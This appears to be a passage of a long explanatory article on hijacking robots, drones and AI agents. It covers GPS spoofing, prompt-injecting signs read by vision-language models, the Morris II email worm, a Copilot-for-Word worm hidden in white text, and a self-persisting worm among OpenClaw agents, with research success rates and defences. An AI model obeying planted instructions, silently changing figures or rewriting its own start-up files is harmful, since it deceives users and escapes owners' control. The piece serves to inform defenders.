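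Darknavy has shown that attackers can also get into a robot through its language model. The G1 uses a ChatGPT model to turn spoken requests into actions. In the attack, as heise describes it, carefully chosen sentences led the model to run system commands as root. The harness made this prompt injection far more serious by giving the voice assistant unlimited rights over the robot's computer. An attacker who can't speak to a robot may still be able to reach its model by placing written instructions in front of its camera.

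## Drones and vision-guided machines: control through false signals

To hijack a Jeep or a Unitree robot, an attacker has to get into one of its computers. Some drones and robots can be attacked without this step. The attacker changes only what reaches the antenna or camera, and the software keeps working as designed.

### How a false signal moves a drone

Navigation satellites, such as those of the American GPS, broadcast precise time signals from about 20,000 kilometres up. As WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026) explains, a receiver compares how long the signals from several satellites took to arrive and calculates its position from the differences. Each satellite gives it one equation:

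c × tᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c × b

Here tᵢ is the measured travel time from satellite i, c is the speed of light, sᵢ is the satellite's position, x is the receiver's position and b is the error of the receiver's own clock. Position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. A timing error of a millionth of a second changes the measured distance to a satellite by about 300 metres.

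Satellite navigation signals are very faint when they reach the ground. In spoofing, an attacker transmits stronger imitations from nearby. The receiver locks on to the imitations, and the attacker gradually changes their timing, which moves the calculated position away from the true one.

The autopilot does the rest. Suppose a drone has orders to hover at point p*, and the false signals add an error d to its true position p. The autopilot steers until the reported position, p + d, equals p*. The drone therefore ends up at

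p = p* − d

If false signals place a drone 50 metres too far north, it flies 50 metres south to correct its position, even though the attacker has sent it no steering command.

### White Sands, 2012

The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security invited the university's researchers to try spoofing a drone's GPS in New Mexico. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the test, which took place at White Sands Missile Range on 19 June 2012. The target was the university's own Hornet Mini, a drone about 1.5 metres long of the kind police forces use. It hovered about 18 metres above the ground while the team transmitted false GPS signals from a hilltop 620 metres away.

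The false signals captured the receiver immediately. When they indicated that the drone was drifting, it moved in the opposite direction. In the last three demonstrations, they indicated a climb, and the drone dropped sharply. A safety pilot stood by to stop it from going out of control.

The team briefly controlled the drone in all three dimensions, but precise control is hard because the attacker has to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and predict how its autopilot will respond. Making a drone crash is much easier. The researchers estimated that more than 100 academics worldwide could build a similar transmitter within a year, and that cheap off-the-shelf equipment would be enough to disrupt a drone's navigation.

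The demonstration used a real product, which Shepard and colleagues say was in its "stock" configuration. But according to the manufacturer's announcement, in Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012), the drone's mode for flying without GPS was off. The test therefore shows what can happen to a drone that relies on GPS, but not how well that mode would have protected it.

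Iran had claimed a more spectacular success six months earlier, after it captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a CIA stealth drone, but how it did so remains disputed. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed engineer says that Iranian specialists cut the drone's communications and fed it false coordinates, so that it landed in Iran instead of at its Afghan base. A senior US official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous". Shepard and colleagues also doubt it, because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. Some experts have suggested that jamming those signals could have made it fall back on civilian ones. WIRED's *Iran’s Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) judged the feat much harder than Iran implied, but not implausible.

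### Checking the position

A drone can check its satellite position against its other sensors. Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, need no outside signal, so a false radio signal can't affect them directly, but their errors build up quickly. A constant acceleration error of a produces a position error of ½at² after t seconds. If a is 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. The drone therefore has to tolerate some disagreement between its sensors, and a false position that drifts slowly may stay within that tolerance.

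A partial check can also fail. The Hornet Mini took its height from an altimeter rather than from GPS, but its software used vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height. This was enough for the Texas team to force the drone down.

Receivers can check the signal itself for signs of forgery. Shepard and colleagues explain that a power meter will detect a very strong imitation but usually miss one only slightly stronger than the real signal. Other tests check for distortion, but ordinary reflections can cause false alarms. Extra antennas help but make the receiver more expensive.

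Authentication is a more direct remedy. The satellite adds a digital signature that receivers can verify and a forger can't produce. When the Texas team wrote in 2012, proposals to add signatures to civilian GPS were still years from use. They also left five minutes between checks of each satellite's signal, a long gap for the Hornet Mini, which could fly for only about 20 minutes. Even with faster checks, signatures would not prevent jamming, and an attacker may be able to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late, so the receiver has to check their timing too.

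### Jamming, false positions and false commands

Jamming drowns out a signal with noise. Jamming alone takes control away from the operator but doesn't give it to the attacker. Spoofing gives the drone a false position. An attacker who seizes the command link poses as the operator and sends orders, which the drone follows even though its position data may still be correct.

In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret describes seizing drones' command links. For a time, his unit exploited a command that told Russian drones to reconnect to their operators. The drones disconnected, failed to reconnect and fell to the ground. These attacks took place in an actual war, but his account is the only evidence for them here. He adds that his unit can overnight lose the ability to bring down a type of drone when Russian engineers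 change its programming or hardware.

Jamming can also give an attacker crude control of a drone if the attacker knows how it will react. Some drones fly back to the last place where they had a good signal. Secret's unit jams such a drone until it turns back, stops jamming until the drone advances again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel.

It is harder to tell who controlled the Ukrainian drones that came down in all three Baltic states within about 48 hours in March 2026. They were on their way to attack Russian oil ports, and one hit the chimney of a power station in Estonia. *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (Military Times, 2026) reports that officials and analysts considered Russian jamming and spoofing a likely cause, but that it was unclear whether Russia was redirecting the drones or only protecting its ports. Small navigation errors also grow over flights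 of up to 1,000 kilometres. In May, Lithuania's foreign minister said that Russia was sending drones into Baltic airspace "deliberately". If he is right, these were takeovers, whereas if the drones merely got lost, Ukraine lost control of them without anyone else gaining it. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four more drones strayed into the Baltic states on the night before 11 November.

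### Flying without a radio link

One defence is to build a drone that needs no outside signal. HotNews.ro's *Cum au ajuns rachetele rusești să confunde Kievul cu Lima* describes how Russia moved towards such drones. Military experts estimated that Ukrainian electronic warfare diverted about 40% of the drones that attacked Kyiv in early autumn. Russia then began steering drones by radio, but Ukraine jammed the link, and the drones flew around searching for a signal, which gave air defences more time to shoot them down. Russia next turned to autonomous guidance, in which a drone uses its last satellite position and its own sensors to continue towards a point such as the city centre.

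Cameras can make this more accurate. The Kyiv Independent reports that one recent Russian drone navigates by comparing the ground with stored images. Other drones can follow a target that a pilot has selected, even after jamming cuts the link.

Another solution is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that it unwinds behind it as it flies. The cable carries video to the operator and commands to the drone, so there is no radio link to jam or seize. The operator can still call off the attack, but the drone can fly only as far as the cable reaches, and the cable may snag or break.

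An autonomous drone isn't limited by a cable, but its operator may not be able to recall it. Suppose a pilot selects a building and then sees children at the door. The pilot can abort if the link still works. If the link is lost, the drone will carry on unless its designers have programmed it to turn back. If it does turn back, an enemy can send it home by jamming the link. If it attacks anyway, jamming no longer protects anyone, and the pilot can't stop the attack. The designers could add a digitally signed recall order, which an enemy couldn't forge but could still jam.

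### Written signs as orders

An attacker can still feed false input to a robot that relies on its camera. Some experimental robots and vehicles decide what to do next using a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. Such a model can read a warning at a roadworks site, but it may also follow a sign that an attacker has put up. This is prompt injection delivered through a camera instead of an email or document.

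In *CHAI* ("command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for words and colours that would make a model choose the attacker's action. They needed no access to the model's internals, but assumed that the attacker knew the model's task and standing instructions. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL, a smaller open-weight model, on two drone tasks, a driving system called DriveLM and a small robot car.

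| Test | What the sign was meant to cause | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing, simulated images | Drone chooses a crowded roof over an empty one | 72.8% | 66.4% |
| DriveLM, street photographs | Car takes a wrong action, such as driving on while people cross | 81.8% | 54.7% |
| CloudTrack, simulated images | Drone identifies a civilian car as the police car it is looking for | 92.0% | 92.5% |
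| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | Car drives towards the obstacle | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | Car drives towards the obstacle | 92.5% | 42.1% |

Without a sign, GPT-4o told the robot car to drive on in 4.3% of cases and InternVL did so in 17.4%, so the attack did not cause some of InternVL's apparent failures. In simulations of complete landing flights, the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but chose a roof covered in debris in 92% of flights with a sign. In one robot-car test, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the risk of a collision but treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

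In CHAI, the attacker knew the machine's task. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 70% to 98% across ten models in simulation, and over 80% on a real ground vehicle, even though the attacker did not know the task.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, found much lower success rates: 27.0% for GPT-4o, 29.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The models used still photographs to plan how a robot arm should sort fruit and vegetables, and no arm moved. The 20 printed notes did not come from an automatic search like CHAI's, and the five that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes that claimed to come from an operator or a safety system succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the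 researchers phrased the robot's task. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the model had read it correctly but given it too much weight.

Covering all text in the image before the model saw it stopped every attack in that study. But a robot that can't read can't find the right medicine on a shelf or follow a warning sign. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that even without such a filter, OpenAI's GPT-5 usually ignored misleading text in images but ignored useful warnings as well. The paper's remedy uses one model to report what the signs say, another to judge whether to follow them, and a third to plan. Misleading signs then succeeded in at most 3.3% of cases. Six of the seven models tested followed at least 90% of the helpful signs, but DeepSeek's followed only 38%.

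Digital signatures are less useful here than they are for satellites. Burbano and colleagues point out that a smart speaker can be set to accept instructions only from members of its household, but that this approach does not work in open places such as public streets. A car there may have to follow directions from a road worker it has never seen before.

### One transmitter, many machines

An attacker can use a false satellite signal or sign to affect every vulnerable machine in range at once. Unlike a worm, the attack doesn't spread from one machine to another, so its reproduction number is zero.

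During air raids, phones in Kyiv often place their users in Lima, Peru, because the false signals that mislead Russian missiles also reach phones. If all the false signals come from one transmitter, they reach a more distant receiver late by the same amount. The receiver attributes the delay to its own clock, the b in the equation, and calculates the same false position as every other receiver. This can confuse many receivers at once, but an attacker who wants to steer drones precisely has to track each one separately, as the Texas team did.

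GPS jamming also affects bystanders. Antena 3's *Bruiaj masiv al GPS-ului de-a lungul întregului Flanc Estic al NATO* (2026) reports that a cargo ship sailing between Gdańsk and the Swedish island of Gotland in August lost its GPS signal for about 24 hours.

CHAI's landing signs worked almost as well with GPT-4o in new scenes (71.4%) as in the scenes used to design them (72.8%). One sign at a busy junction might therefore mislead many passing vehicles if they all used the same model. Removing the sign would end the attack, unless a vehicle's harness had saved the sign's text in memory.

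## Office assistants: a Word document that infects other documents

A printed sign can mislead only the cameras that pass it, but text in an office spreads as people forward emails and build new reports out of old ones. An AI assistant that writes the new text may copy an attacker's instructions into it. Researchers showed this in 2024 with email assistants they had built themselves, and a Norwegian data scientist did so in 2026 with Microsoft Word.

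### Morris II

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi named their worm Morris II after the Morris worm of 1988. In the abstract of their paper, which Schneier reprints in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, they describe it as the first worm designed to target connected generative-AI applications.

The worm relied on the way email assistants look things up. A mailbox is usually too long for a model to read with every request, so the harness searches it first. It turns each stored email into a list of numbers that represents what the email is about, does the same for the new message, and gives the model only the closest matches. A common measure of closeness between a new message v and a stored email e is

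sim(v, e) = (v · e) / (|v| × |e|)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

The attacker's email could therefore sit unused in the mailbox for a while. When the assistant later answered a different message, the harness might retrieve the attacker's email as background. The model then followed the instructions in it and copied them into the reply, along with private details from other emails. The recipient's assistant stored the reply, and the same thing could happen in that mailbox. In another version, the researchers hid the instructions in an image and got the assistant to forward the image as spam.

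*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a review that treats prompt injection as multi-stage malware, distinguishes persistence that depends on retrieval from persistence that doesn't. A poisoned email depends on retrieval. It may stay in a mailbox for years, but it has no effect unless a search selects it. The review also found that worms covered more stages of an attack than any other category, but it included only three worms, and researchers who build a worm for a demonstration have good reason to make it do many things.

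Newer models have long since replaced the ones in this laboratory test (Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and the open-weight LLaVA). The test showed that a model could copy an attack from one mailbox to another, but not whether this would work in software that companies actually use, with a vendor trying to prevent it.

### Halved figures and white text

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. In Word, it can draft a new document from existing ones. Håkon Måløy found that this feature was enough to spread an attack. He has a doctorate in applied machine learning, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*.

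*Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) gives the example of an employee preparing a financial report. She downloads a market analysis from a website she trusts, not knowing that somebody has compromised the site and added a passage to the file. The passage is in small white letters on a white page, so she sees only empty space.

Copilot reads the hidden passage along with the rest of the analysis. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) explains that Word removes colour and font size before it passes a document's text to the model. This is reasonable, since a model that drafts text has little use for font sizes, but it removes the only difference between the hidden passage and the visible text.

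The employee asks Copilot to draft her report and attaches the analysis as a source. In Måløy's demonstration, the hidden passage had two parts. The first was an instruction to change the document, and Copilot halved every financial figure. The second, worded as routine requirements for the document, was an instruction to copy the whole passage into the new report without mentioning it. Copilot wrote the copy in white, eight-point text and mentioned neither change.

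Halving everything makes the change hard to detect. If revenue and costs both fall by half, the profit margin and every other ratio in the report stay the same, so a reader who checks the numbers against one another will find them consistent. Only a comparison with the original accounts would reveal the change.

The employee doesn't have to attach the file, because Copilot can search her OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, for relevant material. Word can base a draft on up to 20 files, emails or meetings. In one of Måløy's tests, Copilot searched for sources for a quarterly report, found the malicious analysis outside the folder that held the other sources, and used it. An attacker still has to write a document relevant enough for the search to return it.

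### After the original has gone

Måløy then left out the market analysis, attached only the infected first-quarter report, and asked Copilot for a second-quarter one. Copilot halved the figures again and added the hidden passage to the new draft.

This second step makes the attack a worm in the sense used here, because the attacker had nothing more to do. It also makes the attack hard to trace. Anyone who investigates the second-quarter report will find that its only source was a colleague's document from the company's own files. Deleting the market analysis or blocking the website it came from would not help.

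Måløy calls his result one of the first public demonstrations of its kind in a mainstream office suite and credits Morris II as an earlier worm. Simon Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", had often seen hidden white text, including in job applications, but never a passage designed to copy itself.

The evidence is considerably stronger than for Morris II, because Måløy used a commercial product and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour. However, The Hacker News reports no use of the attack outside his tests, and neither it nor iTnews, a technology news site, reports how often the attack succeeded. The demonstration covers two steps, from the analysis to one report and from that report to the next. A third step would work much like the second, but the language model rewrites the passage each time instead of copying it exactly. If it dropped a crucial sentence,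 the attack would not spread any further from that report.

The altered figures might also reveal the attack. Suppose true revenue is 100 in both quarters, but the infected first-quarter report shows 50. If the second-quarter draft takes its first-quarter figure from that report and Copilot halves everything again, the draft will show 25 for the first quarter and 50 for the second, and sales will appear to have doubled. An attacker who wanted to remain unnoticed would choose a smaller change.

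### 144 days and two fixes

Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, with videos and the exact text he had used. Microsoft opened a case three days later. It confirmed the behaviour on 31 March, and its product teams started work on a fix the same day.

The first fix arrived on 3 April as part of a new editing feature, Edit with Copilot. On 9 April Måløy confirmed that his original wording no longer worked, but the same day he made the attack work with a different task, manipulating financial figures. Microsoft opened a second case on 10 April.

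Måløy had originally given Microsoft 90 days, until early June, before he would publish, but he moved the date to 15 July at Microsoft's request. The second fix went live on 14 July, when Microsoft upgraded the model behind Copilot for Word to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy modified his instructions and reproduced the whole attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6. He published on 28 July, 144 days after his first report, and the attack still worked that day.

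iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* says that he "broke" the July fix. That is a fair summary of the outcome, although the test on 15 July used a different model from the one Microsoft had just installed. What it showed directly is that moving to a newer model did not remove the weakness. Måløy's own statement is broader. He writes that he reproduced the attack with all of Microsoft's current mitigations in place.

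There appears to be no public report of a later fix, so it is unclear whether the attack still works. When The Hacker News checked, the flaw had no entry in the public catalogues and no separate Microsoft advisory. A company that relies on those catalogues to learn which flaws to fix would not have learned about this one.

Måløy published the mechanism but withheld the text of the hidden passage. He argues that silence would have left organisations just as exposed, because they can't protect themselves from something they don't know about. Withholding the wording only partly answers the objection that he has also informed attackers, since his own experience suggests that new wording isn't hard to find. It took him at most six days after the first fix and one day after the second.

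Microsoft did better with two other flaws that Måløy found in Copilot this year. According to iTnews, a malicious web page could make Copilot save an unwanted memory, which remained across the user's sessions until somebody deleted it. Microsoft fixed this for all customers, who didn't have to do anything. The other flaw let hidden instructions in outside emails change meeting times in a daily summary, add internal material to a reply to the attacker, or make Copilot report a cyberattack that wasn't happening. The fix for this second flaw works only if the customer has turned on the label that marks messages from external senders.

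Such a label is useful because the mail server can identify where a message came from regardless of its contents. A similar label on documents would catch the market analysis but miss the first-quarter report, which an employee wrote on a company computer. To catch the report too, Word would have to record that some of its material came from outside and carry that record into every later draft.

### One sequence of tokens

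Both fixes dealt with particular versions of the attack. The underlying weakness lies in how a language model receives its input.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each one a number. When somebody asks for a draft, the harness joins the developer's standing instructions (s), the user's request (u) and the text of the source documents (d) into a single sequence. From this sequence the model calculates how likely each possible next token is:

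p(yₜ | s, u, d, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the next token of the draft and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens written so far. The harness picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again, until the draft is finished.

The user's request and the attacker's passage enter this calculation in the same way. Any token in d can influence any token in the draft, which is necessary because a draft that used nothing from its sources would be useless. But nothing in the formula restricts d to supplying facts rather than instructions.

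Developers do try to add such a rule. They can mark where the source text begins and ends, and David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre notes that Microsoft found this makes injection harder. But the markers are themselves tokens, and the model has to learn what they mean. Developers can also train a model on examples in which a document contains an order and the right response is to ignore it. Training adjusts the model's parameters until it is unlikely to obey, but it still could, and nobody can test every wording.

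A small probability gives much less protection against an attacker than against an accident. Suppose a model has learned to ignore 99 out of 100 malicious wordings. An attacker can buy a licence and try different ones in private. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n wordings works is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

or 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. The attacker then uses the successful wording on everyone else, and the 99% rate is no help to them.

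Documents can also contain legitimate instructions, a difficulty that better labelling would not remove. A company's report template may ask for all amounts in thousands of euros and a list of sources at the end, and an employee who attaches it wants Copilot to comply. An assistant that ignored every instruction in a document would be safer but less useful. Whether the assistant should follow an instruction in a source depends on what the user intended, which it has to infer from the same sequence of tokens.

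### Why databases were easier to repair

Programmers have solved a problem that looks very similar. Suppose the letting agency's website lets staff look up a tenant by surname. A carelessly written program builds the database command by pasting the typed text between two quotation marks. If that text contains a quotation mark, the database treats it as the end of the surname and reads the rest as part of the command. This is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to communicate with databases.

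The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The database parses the command without the surname, so nothing in the surname can change the command's structure. If somebody types an entire command into the box, the database searches for a tenant with that text as their surname.

This protection holds for every possible input, so defenders don't have to foresee an attack, recognise it or estimate its chance of success. David C points to a similar remedy in some ARM processors, which tag pieces of memory with their purpose and prevent them from being used for any other.

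A language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'", and the usual defences try to impose the distinction from outside. He particularly distrusts filters that look for known malicious phrases, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Whatever its internal design, the first Copilot fix had much the same effect as such a filter, because it stopped one wording but not the next.

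His argument is about the model, and the products built on it aren't necessarily all equally exposed. The harness can block harmful actions, and some designs keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. The Word attack is hard to stop this way because its harmful action is writing text in a document, which is what the user asked for.

David C uses database injection as a historical warning. It was first described in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few owners had protected them. A decade of break-ins then led to safer defaults. He fears a similar wave of attacks as companies build language models into most of their software. Unlike these companies, website owners in 2010 already had a complete remedy available.

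### Can another model check the document?

A second model could inspect each document before Copilot uses it. Microsoft has classifiers that look for injected instructions, but it says they may not be available in every Copilot scenario. It also inspects incoming email, but that check would not cover a file downloaded from a website.

Måløy objects that a model has to read a text to judge it, and by then the text has already influenced the judgement. iTnews also reports his argument that a checker able to recognise a sophisticated attack must be roughly as capable as the model it protects, so it would be open to the same kind of manipulation.

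This shows that a checker can't guarantee protection, but it may still be worth having. With a checker in place, an attacker needs one passage that deceives two models. If the checker can only answer yes or no, deceiving it does nothing more than let the passage through. If 10% of wordings get past each model and the two fail independently, only 1% get past both. However, two models with similar training will probably make many of the same mistakes.

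Some checks don't need a model. A Word file records the colour of every letter, so ordinary software could remove white text on a white background before Copilot reads the page. That would have stopped the demonstration as Måløy set it up, but it would miss instructions in plain black letters on page 90 of an appendix, which most people would never read either.

Måløy advises customers to treat outside documents as untrusted, and to review attachments before drafting and the result before sharing it. The advice is sensible, but he doesn't claim that it solves the problem. It is hard to follow because people use a drafting assistant largely to avoid reading many documents closely.

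### How fast it could spread

An infected Word document does nothing until somebody starts a draft or an edit with Copilot while the document is among the sources. The attack is therefore not "zero-click", and in this respect it resembles a virus in Spafford's sense. Word documents also carried viruses in the 1990s, through small programs called macros. Microsoft could eventually block macros by default in files from the Internet, but it can't block text.

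An employee spreads the infection when she bases her new report on last quarter's. This is a normal use of the software, so warning her about strange emails and suspicious attachments will not help.

For documents, the reproduction number is roughly

R = k × q

where k is the number of new documents that people draft from an infected one before somebody cleans or deletes it, and q is the chance that Copilot copies the instructions into each. As an invented example, suppose k is 4 and q is one half, so that R is 2. One infected report then leads to 30 more in four rounds. If people write the report every quarter, four rounds take a year. If they write it every week, they take a month. The 1988 worm reached thousands of machines overnight because it didn't have to wait for anyone to begin a report.

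The formula also shows that training doesn't have to be perfect to prevent an outbreak. If k is 4, the spread dies out once q falls below one quarter. But the relevant q is the rate for the attacker's wording, and he will have chosen wording that works well.

Automatic searching could raise k, because people would use infected documents without selecting them. If 5% of the files Copilot might draw on carry the instructions and it picks 20 at random, the chance that at least one is infected is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real searches select by relevance and often use fewer sources, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that an infection could speed up as it spreads through a company's files.

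The slow pace gives defenders time if they are looking for infections. Copilot runs through Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft can block a known wording of the attack for everybody at once, much as Sprint cut off the Jeeps. But the infected documents would remain in people's folders, and a company would have to find the original and every document infected from it. A quarterly report may sit unused for three months. Defenders have far less time to react to an agent that reads incoming messages unprompted and can rewrite its own start-up files.

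## Personal agents: instructions that survive a restart and spread by message

OpenClaw is an agent of this kind. People install it on their own computers, connect it to a language model they choose and give it orders through chat apps. It can manage files, operate a web browser and use the shell, a program that runs typed commands with the user's permissions. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) cite the project's own count of more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. They built a worm that spreads among these agents by chat message.

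### What OpenClaw loads when it starts

A language model retains nothing between sessions, so OpenClaw's harness keeps what the agent needs in text files. AGENTS.md holds working rules, including what to do when a session starts. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality and limits, and MEMORY.md stores what it has learned. At the start of every session, the harness loads these files into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any request.

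Owners can extend an agent with skills, which are packages of instructions and code from an online marketplace called ClawHub. Anyone can publish a skill there. An automatic scanner checks skills for malware, but no person has to review them. Once installed, a skill has all the agent's permissions.

Those rights are broad. By default, the harness carries out any tool request the model makes without asking the owner, and many owners encourage this with instructions such as "default to action, not permission". *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying autonomous agents, finds that users typically give OpenClaw more autonomy than it was designed to have. It also notes that OpenClaw stores digital keys and other credentials unencrypted on the user's computer.

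### How a message becomes a standing order

An agent that can write files can also rewrite the files that contain its instructions. This is convenient when an owner asks for shorter replies, because the agent can add a line to SOUL.md and will still follow it next month. But the harness doesn't check who asked for the change. If a stranger in a group chat makes a similar request and the model complies, the stranger's wording goes into the same file.

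In the notation used for the Word attack, the next restart moves that text from d, the outside material that the model reads, to s, the standing instructions. Nothing in the file shows that the text came from a stranger. Restarting OpenClaw loads the attacker's instruction again, whereas shutting down a computer removed the Morris worm.

### 2,250 attempts to infect an agent

Zhang and colleagues originally called their worm ClawWorm. They tested it on unmodified OpenClaw, a real product, but all the agents ran on one machine belonging to the researchers and communicated through simulated chat channels.

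The researchers infected one agent by hand. When another agent joined the chat, the infected one tried to get it to save the worm's text in AGENTS.md. Part of that text was a task for the new agent to perform each time it started. The rest was an instruction to pass on the whole text whenever the agent replied or used a tool in a shared channel.

The text could reach a new agent through a link to a web page, a malicious skill that the infected agent recommended, or directly in a chat message. The worm also carried one of three payloads, which are tasks that an infected agent performs besides spreading the worm. One collected information about the computer, another wasted the computer's processing power, and the third opened a command channel by fetching further instructions from the attacker's website.

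The team ran each of the 45 combinations of three routes, three payloads and five models 50 times. A trial counted as a success only if the new agent saved the text, carried out the payload after a restart and then passed the worm on while answering a harmless request. This happened in 63% of the 2,250 trials.

| Route to the next agent | Complete success, five models | Success per hop in chains | Average chain, with a limit of five hops |
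|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a web page | 51% | 86% | 4.1 |
| Malicious skill | 82% | 96% | 4.8 |
| Text in a chat message | 55% | 74% | 3.0 |

The worm's success rate depended on the model as much as on the route. It succeeded in 84% of trials with MiniMax-M2.5, 78% with DeepSeek-V3.2, 56% with GLM-5, 56% with NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super, and 40% with Kimi-K2.5. The team tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

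The 82% figure for skills may leave out agents that would have declined to install the skill, because Zhang and colleagues list "pre-installed skill packages" among the parts of the experiment that they scripted.

The worm's infected agents could make three attempts on each target, with up to eight exchanges per attempt. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate rose from 54% after one attempt to 78% after three. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached about 90% (1 − 0.46³), so an agent that resisted once was more likely than average to resist again.

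Some agents spread the worm without running its payload. Kimi-K2.5 saved the worm's text in 65% of trials and spread the worm in 55%, but it ran the payload in only 48%, often because it refused a suspicious command after the restart. An owner who looks only for harmful actions would miss such an agent.

In a separate test, the researchers restarted 90 infected agents five times each. The text was still in the start-up file after every restart, and the agents acted on it 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the route. This test and the chain tests apparently used only MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant model, so their results probably overstate what would happen with the other models.

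### Why text copies degrade

With MiniMax-M2.5, a direct chat message was the most effective way to infect a single agent, at 96%, but the least effective in chains. Each agent that passes on the text itself has to generate it again, and models tend to paraphrase. A web link or skill recommendation instead sends the next agent to the original file, which ordinary software copies exactly. As the direct messages were passed on, an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague, and the file-editing directions became vaguer. The worm had each infected agent check the new copy word for word, but errors still built up.

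About two chains in three would last for ten hops at 96% per hop, but only one in twenty would at 74%. Paraphrasing does help the attacker in one way, because a filter that searches for the worm's exact wording will miss altered copies.

A worm can survive the loss of many individual chains if each infected agent meets enough others. Zhang and colleagues modelled this for 40,000 agents. In their model each agent contacts k others per round, an attempt succeeds with probability p, and owners clean a share γ of infected agents per round. In the long run, the infected share settles at

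I = 1 − [−ln(1 − γ)] / ln(1 + kp)

With Kimi-K2.5 (p = 0.40), five contacts and 5% of infected agents cleaned per round, this gives 1 − 0.051/1.10, or about 95%. If owners clean half the infected agents every round, the result is still 37%. The team concludes that cleaning alone cannot contain the worm.

That conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The figure of five contacts per round is assumed, not measured. With one contact per round, a success rate of 63% and half the agents cleaned each round, the outbreak dies out. In the model, a cleaned agent can also catch the worm again at once, but an owner who has just found a worm would probably change some settings. Real chat channels also contain people, who might notice one agent telling another to edit its start-up file.

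### The same worm in Hermes Agent

Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, does much the same job as OpenClaw but has separate code and stronger protections. It scans skills for dangerous patterns before installing them. It also loads only a short description of each skill at the start and fetches the full text when needed.

These protections blocked the original worm every time. Zhang and colleagues then wrote three new versions of the malicious skill, and all three passed the scanner, which checks commands for known patterns but doesn't analyze what sentences mean. The adapted worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with MiniMax-M2.5, compared with 91% for attacks through skills on OpenClaw with the same model.

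The test adds evidence that the weakness comes from a shared design, in which a model can edit files that later control its behavior, rather than from a mistake in OpenClaw's code. It also shows that design choices can make a worm less effective. However, the test covers only skills. Hermes refused to open the researchers' web page because the page was on a private network, so the refusal is weak evidence of how it would treat a page on the public Internet.

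### Written warnings, blocked commands and the sandbox

The simplest defence is to add a warning to the agent's own files. Zhang and colleagues tested three such warnings on four of the five models, based on advice that OpenClaw users share. Without a warning, the worm succeeded in 65% of trials. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55%, and a rule to treat messages and web pages as data reduced it to 53%. With the strictest warning, a rule against agents ever changing their own files at the request of a message, web page or skill, the worm still succeeded in 37% of trials.

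The trial records suggest this happened because the warning and the worm's text ended up in the same file with the same authority, and the model tended to follow whichever gave more specific steps.

OpenClaw also has controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. An owner can limit the shell to a few harmless commands or turn it off. Restricting the shell this way reduced the worm's complete success rate to zero, but only because the payloads could no longer run. Agents still saved the worm in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, because OpenClaw edits files through a separate tool.

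The sandbox stopped the worm entirely. With this setting on, OpenClaw runs all tools, including the one that edits files, in a temporary environment that it discards after the session. A message may persuade an agent to edit AGENTS.md, but the edit never reaches the real file. To get around this, an attacker would need a flaw in the sandbox itself. During a session, however, the agent could still follow a stranger's instructions and send out something it shouldn't.

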